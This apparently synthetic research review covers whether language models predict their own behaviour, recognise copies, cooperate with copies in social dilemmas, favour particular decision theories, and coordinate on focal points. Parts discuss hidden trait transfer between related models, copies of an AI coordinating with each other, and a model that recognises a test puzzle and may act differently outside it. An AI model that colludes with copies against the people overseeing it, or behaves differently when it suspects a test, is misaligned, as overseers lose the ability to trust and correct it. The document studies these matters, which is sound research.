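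*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on instruction-following versions of the same two models. The researchers collected odd behaviours from responses to real users' prompts and measured which edits to the prompt changed them. For example, renaming two parameters in some code might stop a model from misdescribing what the code does. They trained both models on 23,944 examples of each model's behaviour. Training improved their predictions, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

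Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. Any advantage a model has in predicting itself may be fragile. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when models had to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before any inside information helps, and this may take more data when the tasks are varied.

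Training a model to describe itself can change how it behaves, so it may learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, limited this problem by penalising Qwen3-8B for drifting from its original answers while training it to explain its behaviour. Some drift remained, but where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

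The researchers also transferred internal activity from one prompt to another. Transfers that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Training can apparently make a model's reports draw on the same processing as its behaviour, which an agent would need in order to predict what a copy will do.

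### What models report without special training

Most of these results come from models that researchers trained for the purpose. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models without such training, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often each of 12 models did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, lie or break a policy. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

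| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
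| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Averaging removes some noise, which gives the averages an advantage over a single report. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every model. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. An agent that asked itself "What would I do?" would therefore predict a different model almost as well as a copy. The study found no evidence that frontier models predicted their own behaviour better than smaller models did.

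Similarity between the models doesn't fully explain this. In tests of whether agents follow a policy, up to 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so the models had distinctive behavior to predict. Self-prediction still reached only 0.11 and 0.22 on the two tests of this kind, but the models saw only the start of each task.

Models also predicted that they would behave better than AI agents in general. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves. If models treat defection as bad behaviour, an agent that trusts its own report will expect too much cooperation from a copy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found that self-reports had little relation to how people rated the models' behaviour.

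Mayne and colleagues have more encouraging results for models without special training. They had a model explain its answer to a question, then showed the explanation to other models that were predicting its answer to a similar question. The explanation removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. It worked better than one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

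The two studies test different kinds of self-knowledge. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model explains one answer, and the prediction is about a nearly identical case. Blandfort and Pawar ask for a rate across many situations. They suggest that a model's processing of one prompt contains information about its answer to that prompt, but that no single run contains its overall rate. Choosing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is more like giving a single answer, so self-prediction may work better there than for an agent's general tendencies. This is untested, because none of the nine evaluations is a game between agents. To predict general tendencies, an agent would do better to consult a record of how models have behaved.

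### Recognising a copy by its writing

An agent that hasn't been told whether it is dealing with a copy might try to work this out from the other agent's messages. A model's weights don't store its ordinary conversations, so recognising a copy's text is the same task as recognising its own. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes this as identifying the author from regularities in the text rather than from memory.

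In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then asked every model which of the ten had written each text. The models answered correctly 10.3% of the time for one length and 10.9% for the other, while random guessing would give 10%. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

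The models also did badly when asked only whether they had written a text themselves. Their average accuracy was 82% for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500, while always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of the texts, although it had written only a tenth. In one case GPT-5 dismissed its own name on the list, reasoning that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

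Earlier studies were more positive. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes several, including one in which a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters recognised its own text across various tasks after training as an assistant. The version without that training did poorly. Bai and colleagues reply that the reported improvements over guessing were minimal. Some tests compare a model's text with a person's. A model could pass these by recognising AI writing in general, but an agent looking for copies has to tell its own model from other models.

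Models may react differently to their own text even if they can't tell who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were less uncertain about what to write next after reading their own writing than after reading another model's, even when both models were playing a pirate or a scientist. The effect was smaller when the two personas didn't match.

Blandfort and Pawar note that separate classifier programs can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, so the text does contain evidence of its authorship. An owner could give an agent such a classifier, which would help it recognise that another agent has the same weights but would not reveal that agent's instructions.

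### Traits that pass between related models

A shared origin may also matter in ways that nobody can see in a model's text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the trait, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

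Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small Qwen model. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers apparently affected the student this way only if it had started from the same or very similar weights as the teacher.

The effect may depend on the training method as well as on shared origins. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The student also has to train on the teacher's output, whereas two deployed copies that exchange lists of numbers don't change each other's weights. These experiments therefore give no evidence that deployed agents can pass each other hidden messages.

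## Do language models cooperate more when they think the other player is like them?

Language models are bad at recognising copies of themselves, but an owner or a researcher can tell a model whom it is playing. Any effect of telling it depends on how it would play without being told. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect when they play a social dilemma once, whether or not they reason first.

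In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found far more variation when 25 models played 38 games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Trials averaged about 16 decisions, so many of the games were presumably repeated, which gives players a reason to cooperate regardless of likeness. A model's developer was the best predictor of how much it cooperated, but cooperation also changed between generations of the same developer's models. Over four generations of OpenAI's models, it fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An experiment measuring the effect of likeness therefore has to compare how much the same model cooperates with and without information about the other player.

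### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, two players received 10 points each, and every point either contributed gave 0.8 points to each player. If both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In half of the games, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other half, it falsely described the opponent as the same model, so GPT-4o's prompt named GPT-4o as its opponent. The prompt also told each model to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. Under each description of the opponent, each pair played 100 games for each of the nine combinations of instructions.

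The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent, in games where both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Both told to favour the group | Neither told anything | Both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
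| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Selfish models contributed more, while public-spirited ones contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that the public-spirited models may have been wary of defection by an equally capable opponent. The cap on contributions may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that already contributes nearly everything can't contribute much more. For every model except Llama 4, the name changed contributions by two or three points in the first round, before the models had seen how their opponents played.

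The effect shrank in a second study, in which the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons or reminding the models of their opponent's name in every round. No average change exceeded 1.3 points, compared with a maximum of 4.2 in the first study. With two selfish players, Llama 4 and Qwen3 now contributed slightly less when the prompt gave their own names. The reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" and took the repetition as a sign that the game was competitive.

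The models may also not have understood that they were supposed to be playing themselves. The prompt named the other player but didn't say that the name was the model's own. The models rarely commented on playing themselves, and Sonnet 4 once remarked that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested it was playing another AI and not a person.

In a third study, four real copies of one model played together with the same instruction, for 50 games under each condition. Identifying the players by their model's name raised Sonnet 4's contributions by up to 2.5 points when it was told to favour the group, although it had lowered them in the two-player games. Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more with the name and that instruction, but less with the name when told to be selfish. The name raised Qwen3's contributions by up to 2.5 points when it was told to be selfish, and didn't significantly change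 GPT-4o's. Seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

These results show that an opponent's name can affect play, but not that it reliably increases cooperation. The direction of the effect changed with the instruction, the wording and the number of players. Instructions to be selfish or cooperative don't reliably have the intended effect either. *More at Stake* (2026) tested five models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative.

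### Same identity or same reasoning?

A model might cooperate with a copy out of something like loyalty, or because it infers that the copy will decide as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) separated these explanations in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. According to Kundu and colleagues' summary of the study, the prompts told each model whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. When the other player's choice matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

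This means that a model from another company could get as much cooperation as a copy if it could show that it reasons similarly. It also means that a shared name should not help two copies cooperate if their prompts lead them to different decisions.

The seven models also differed in how they responded to an instruction to be "rational", which had opposite effects on different model families. This is perhaps unsurprising, since theories of rational choice disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Still, Za and colleagues could use a model's choices in five to ten scenarios to account for an average of 51% of the variation in its behaviour in new ones, and 70% at best. An agent with a short record of a dissimilar partner's choices could therefore make a useful forecast of that partner's behaviour without relying on similarity.

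### A similarity score from 0 to 100%

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models respond to how similar the other player is said to be. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its points and that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, defined as how alike the two were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that both agents had the same information and that each was independently trying to maximise its own points. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each value.

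The researchers needed several attempts to find this wording. Their first version said only that the model was X% similar to its opponent. The model sometimes took this to mean similarity in style or values, sometimes the chance that the two answers were correlated, and sometimes the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores then divided the models into four groups.

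| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0 to 100%, becoming complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0 |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score, with a slow rise |

Ten answers are too few to estimate rates exactly, so Claude's peak of 70% could easily be 15 points too high or low. But the jump from no cooperation to full cooperation in six models is far too large to be chance.

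The models' written reasoning helps explain where they switched. Many treated the score, *s*, as the chance that the other player would make the same choice as them. They usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 50%. A few assumed that it would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*, which raises the threshold to 75%. In one answer at a score of 80%, Claude used this second assumption, calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated.

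Further tests supported the first assumption, which gives the same threshold as the similarity equilibrium. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 lowered the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it did not qualitatively change how the models played. Gemini followed the theory more closely when it reasoned for longer, and with high reasoning effort it switched sharply to cooperation at 50%.

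Kundu and colleagues had another model search the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was a major consideration for every model at every score. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the two players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so because they expected to earn more. This fits Za and colleagues' finding that identity itself doesn't matter.

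GPT-5.4 mini reasoned like a causal decision theorist. At a score of 100%, it worked out that defection was better against either move and concluded that both players would defect. Claude used the same argument when it defected at 100%. A perfect score can support defection if the model first decides what is rational and then assumes that its twin agrees, or cooperation if it first assumes that the choices match and then compares the two matching outcomes. This may be why Claude cooperated less as the score approached 100%, though it doesn't explain why the other six models reasoned the other way.

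Some of the models' choices had little to do with the similarity score. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers restated each score as a difference ("20% different" instead of "80% similar"), Claude defected at every level and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. A model that calculates expected payoffs should make the same choice under both descriptions, as Gemini did.

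### Three players and other games

Likeness increased cooperation much less in a three-player public goods game, in which the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.5. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, which it did at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%. Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

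A contributor gives up one unit and gets back half a unit for itself and another half for each other player who follows, so it breaks even if one of the two follows. At a score of 60%, 1.2 others follow on average, and the contributor gets back 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 units. The similarity equilibrium therefore has the same 50% threshold as in the two-player game, even though, as Kundu and colleagues point out, both other players follow only 25% of the time if each follows with probability 50%. Most of the models contributed far less than they would in this equilibrium. They may have used a rule that works for two players without adapting it to three.

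In games where players are already inclined to cooperate, a low similarity score had more effect than a high one. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Most models hunted the stag when the prompt didn't mention similarity, and low scores made them choose the hare more often. In *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Gemma swerved in nearly every game at most scores but never at 0%. The reasoning was that a completely different driver would swerve, so going straight was safe.

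### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score should affect an agent's choice only if it helps predict what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models where the score came from. The ten supposed sources included an expert-level exam, a set of Newcomb-like problems, moral dilemmas, a survey of everyday interests and the prisoner's dilemma itself. Two were random, with an outside process rolling dice or tossing coins for each model.

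The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from coins or dice. DeepSeek and Gemma generally recognised these scores as noise, but at a score of 100% one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. People make similar mistakes, and Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. When the source was named, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with the score and no longer collapsed near 100%, so the collapse in the first experiment may have depended on the exact prompt.

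The researchers then gave the five models real scores and had them play each other. For each of four tests, they calculated some scores by formula, mostly from the share of identical answers, and had the models judge the rest. The judging model saw the other model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers. The table gives the average payoff per player, which is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates.

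| Test behind the score | Score from a formula | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the hard exam questions, so the formula gave them low similarity scores and nearly all of them defected. When they read each other's reasoning about the same questions, they judged themselves much more alike and mostly cooperated. These judgements varied more with which model was judging than with the test or the model being judged. A model that finds almost any well-written argument similar to its own will give high scores even to agents that behave differently from it.

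GPT-5.4 mini defects at any similarity score. If it always defects and the other four models always cooperate, it gets 3 against each of them, they each get 0 against it, and the average payoff is 1.80. This is also the highest average that Kundu and colleagues recorded with any scoring method. An average of 1.80 therefore doesn't by itself show that similarity scores succeeded, because it could include four pairings in which a model cooperated with a partner that always defects.

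### Which decision theory do models favour?

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. DTBench, a multiple-choice test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about how similar agents behave. According to Epoch AI, the test has 537 questions, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have correct answers and test, for example, whether a model knows what a particular theory recommends. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer.

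In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. The best models therefore understand what the theories recommend, so a preference for one theory over another is unlikely to come from a simple misunderstanding.

Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to favour EDT over CDT on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Kundu and colleagues quote the same trend from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so the result is mainly evidence that more capable models are less inclined towards CDT. When asked openly for their favourite theory, models usually name FDT or a closely related theory.

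One possible explanation is that all models lean towards EDT and the more capable ones are better at working out what it recommends. DTBench tested this by comparing answers about the same scenario. A model's general ability still predicted how much it favoured EDT after controlling for how well it answered the capability questions about that scenario, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's main models, the preference for EDT correlates as strongly with release date as with ability. Anything that changed steadily from one release to the next, including the training text, would therefore fit the data equally well.

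Training text is a plausible cause. The online forum LessWrong hosts many posts about these puzzles, and in a 2013 survey its users preferred taking one box to taking two by about nine to one, while professional philosophers lean toward taking two. Anthropic may have trained its models on more text of this kind, and other companies' models may have picked up the preference by training on Claude's answers.

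*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* lists further possibilities, including that human raters reward answers that sound cooperative and that one-boxing is simply correct. The post also describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then reduced the million dollars in the opaque box to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth $990.99 on average and taking both $1,010.01, so EDT recommends taking both. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

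Only DeepSeek and Kimi changed their answers. Grok calculated the same two averages as DeepSeek and still took one box. An agent following EDT would have switched, so Grok seems to have stuck to a familiar answer even though its own calculation favored two boxes. Some of the other models may have assumed a perfect predictor, in which case one box is still better by a dollar. Each model answered only a few questions, and some accounts had personal settings, so this is weak evidence about any one model.

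Models may also fit their answers to the questioner's apparent views. People who mention functional decision theory (FDT) usually favor it, and a model can pick up on that. In another informal test, on Newcomb's problem, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

### Training Kimi to defect against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an experiment from August 2026, shows how training could change these preferences. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 32 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against another instance with the same weights and prompt. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's answers and makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

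In one of the games, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each can hold its price or cut it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both cut, each gets 0. If only one cuts, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem.

At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and training reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, a cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 0.47 points, while a defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely. The same happens with any mixture of the two. As defection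 spreads, all the answers earn less, until every copy defects and earns zero points.

The training method compares one answer with another while holding the rest of the group fixed, just as a CDT agent holds its twin's choice fixed. It therefore gives no credit to cooperation for being the policy that all 16 answers share. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that when rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its action, certain learning agents can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT. So it was unsurprising that Kimi learned to defect. The researchers wanted to know whether it would also come to favor CDT more in general.

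After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. The others included answers to questions about predictors and stag hunts, and to abstract questions. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not forgotten what the theories recommend.

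The change was far from complete and depended on the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. After training, it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

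The researchers stress that they designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and that no company is likely to train a commercial model on games like these. Training for agents that work as a team would probably have the opposite effect. If each agent's score is the team's total, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, so cooperating always raises the total by 1. One of DTBench's developers suggested in the comments that stronger models' preference for EDT is a sign that companies have not yet done much competitive training. Some commenters also thought FDT itself would recommend defecting in this setting, because training rewards an answer only for beating the group's average, and copies cannot all beat their own average, however well they cooperate.

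### Do models act on the theories they describe?

The Kimi experiment is more direct evidence of a link between behaviour and stated opinions than a correlation between test scores. When the researchers rewarded Kimi's moves in games, its answers to philosophical questions changed. But Kimi reasoned in writing before each move, so training also reinforced the arguments for causal decision theory (CDT) that came before a defection. The experiment can't show whether learning to defect would change the opinions of a model that never wrote such arguments.

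A model's written reasoning may not reveal why it chose as it did. Long and Teplica cite studies in which models' explanations were a poor guide to their decisions. In the similarity experiments, Claude argued well both for cooperating and for defecting at the same score of 80%. The way some models responded to changes in the payoffs is stronger evidence that they calculate. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma switched at lower scores when the benefit of cooperation rose, as the theory predicted, and they could hardly have memorised a threshold for each set of payoffs.

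Models can recognise these puzzles, though. In an answer from the start of its training, Kimi identified the market stalls scenario as a prisoner's dilemma, compared it with Newcomb's problem and named Hofstadter. It then noted that "many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation" and cooperated. A model that cooperates because it recognises a test might defect against a copy in an ordinary purchase or negotiation that doesn't look like a puzzle.

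Kimi's argument also relied on the two copies giving the same output, which random sampling doesn't guarantee. An EDT agent defects if it knows its own rate of cooperation, but if it doesn't know the rate, its choice is some evidence about what its copy will do. Suppose it considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate two times in three, and if it defects, one time in three. In the market game, its expected payoff is then 1/3 of a point for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting, so it defects. It would cooperate only if it thought its rate was probably close to 0 or 100%. The six models that cooperated at high similarity scores may well have rates that extreme, since they nearly always made the same choice when asked again, but none of them could have learned this from within a single game.

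## Do copies settle on the same answer without talking, and can they avoid it when they should?

In coordination and divergence games, players can't work out which option to choose from the payoffs alone, so copies have to rely on something else. Their similarity helps when they need to choose the same option, but makes it harder to choose different ones.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place would have worked just as well if both people went there.

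Which answer stands out depends on what people share. Schelling told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that many of the people he asked were students at Yale, where he was teaching. He also recalled a cross-country trip with two companions. The obvious place for them to meet was a city's main post office, because each had given his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail.

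Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways in which an option can stand out:

- *Primary salience*: the option comes to mind even when there is no reason to match anyone.
- *Secondary salience*: a player chooses the option because it expects the option to come to other people's minds.
- *Schelling salience*: a rule that everyone could follow singles out the option, whether or not it is anyone's first thought.

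Language models give different answers when they have to match another model. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models for any positive number, 37% of the answers were 7, 33% were 42 and only 6% were 1. When the models had to match another model, 79% of the answers were 1. A model that guessed the most popular number would have answered 7, but a simple rule leads to 1, because it is the lowest positive number. Similarly, the share of models naming "e", the most common letter in English, rose from 8% to 50% when they had to match.

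When people had to match on a month, November rose from 11% of their answers to 36%, presumably because they took part on 24 November. The models' most common answer was January.

### How often two agents agree

In symbols, the agreement rate of two agents is Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are their probabilities of giving answer *i*.

Suppose that models A and B each name one of three cities.

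| | Paris | Tokyo | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two copies of A agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and two copies of B agree with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. A and B agree with probability 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39. The two same-model pairs average 0.58, 0.19 higher than the mixed pair.

Averaged over the two models, same-model pairs always agree at least as often as mixed pairs. The gap equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, here (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.19, and a sum of squares can't be negative. An individual model can still agree more often with the other model than with its own copy, as B does here because A nearly always gives B's most likely answer.

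Deterministic exact copies always fail a divergence game. Two copies that draw independently from the same probabilities do best by choosing uniformly among all *n* options, which reduces their agreement rate to 1/*n*, or 1/3 with three cities and 1/100 with a hundred. Dissimilar agents can do better without randomness. If one always says Paris and the other always says Tokyo, they never agree.

### Copies, mixed pairs and people

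Ballestero and colleagues tested models and people in three conditions. In one, subjects just picked an answer on each topic. The other two offered a reward, one for giving the same answer as another subject and one for giving a different answer. The 301 people could win a dollar, while the models were told only that they would "receive a reward". Each of the 16 models answered 50 times per topic in each condition, for a total of 28,800 answers.

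| Agreement rate | Picking | Paid to match | Paid to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies are much better than people at matching, but much of this is habit, since they already agree 58% of the time without a reward. The table probably understates how much they respond to the reward, because the prompts in the two reward conditions asked models to think thoroughly and the picking prompt didn't. When 14 of the models were given the picking prompt with this request added, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%.

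For some models, trying to match made agreement less likely. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when they were just picking an answer, but 79% when they were rewarded for matching.

Copies were much worse than people at giving different answers. Gemma3-27B hardly responded to the reward for differing, and its copies still agreed 93% of the time. Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better. Copies of the ten reasoning models agreed 17% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the other six, calculated from the published rates for each model. The two groups were about equally good at matching, at 71% for the reasoning models and 76% for the others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better at avoiding the same answer.

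Pairs of different models differed almost as reliably as pairs of people when that was the goal, and matched more often than people when the goal was to match. But pairs that agreed more when simply picking an answer also tended to agree more when paid to differ, so replacing one copy with a model that tends to pick very similar answers may not help much.

### Why copies choose the same unusual answer

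The models seem to have understood the task. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the models' written reasoning, and found that models rewarded for differing mostly looked for an obscure answer or one the other player wouldn't expect. But a copy that reasons the same way is likely to find the same obscure answer. When asked for a month, the models chose September 30% of the time, compared with 8% for a uniform random choice.

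The models agreed too often even though they knew plenty of valid answers. When the researchers asked 14 of them to list 100 valid answers (or every valid answer, for months and letters) and then choose one at random, the models filled the lists easily, and agreement between copies fell to 12%. This is a large improvement, but uniform draws from the same lists would agree only about 2% of the time.

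The researchers also compared these random choices with the answers the same model gave when it was simply rewarded for differing. The two matched only 4% of the time, as rarely as two people's answers. So two copies can avoid giving the same answer quite well if one picks at random from a list and the other looks for something obscure, but someone has to decide which copy does which.

Raising the temperature made copies agree less in every condition. It helped them differ but made them worse at matching, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Even at the highest setting, copies were worse than people at differing.

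Personas had a similar effect. The researchers told each model to answer as one of 50 people from the human sample, described by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. Copies then behaved more like people, but still agreed more often than people did when paid to differ. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder and didn't help models differ.

Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy of itself made little difference. Agreement between copies rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2 points when differing was rewarded. The models did write more about choosing at random when they were trying to differ. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Kundu and colleagues, several models went from no cooperation to full cooperation when given information about their similarity to the other player. In that game, similarity can change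 which action is best. In a divergence game, the agent learns only that its copy will probably have the same idea, and the agent still needs a way to choose something else.

### Focal points that people see and models miss

Models don't always find the options that stand out to people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2010 experiment in which about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham chose from short lists. Each city had 14 questions, with three versions of the instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or try to pick the same option as a partner. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

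The main analysis pooled the answers of seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, so it mostly measures agreement between different models. The models beat people at picking, and held their own on the Amsterdam questions when they had to match. On the Nottingham questions, people were clearly better at guessing and matching. Three questions had the largest gaps:

- **Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening.** People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.
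- **Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario.** People favoured Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first in the list.
- **Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy.** People chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when they were only picking.

The models also sometimes passed over the obvious answer for a subtler one. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

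Longer reasoning didn't help. When Aharon and colleagues increased GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort, the model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Because the researchers had shuffled the lists, choosing the first option led to different answers in different runs. But two exact copies would see the same list, so the rule would work well for them.

A hint about culture was more useful. When told that they and their partner were from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 on that question. But the hint didn't help them choose Florida. When advised to pick the option most unlike the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only Canadian province in the list, and matched each other about as well as people had on Florida. They would still have failed to match a person, because the two groups had different focal points.

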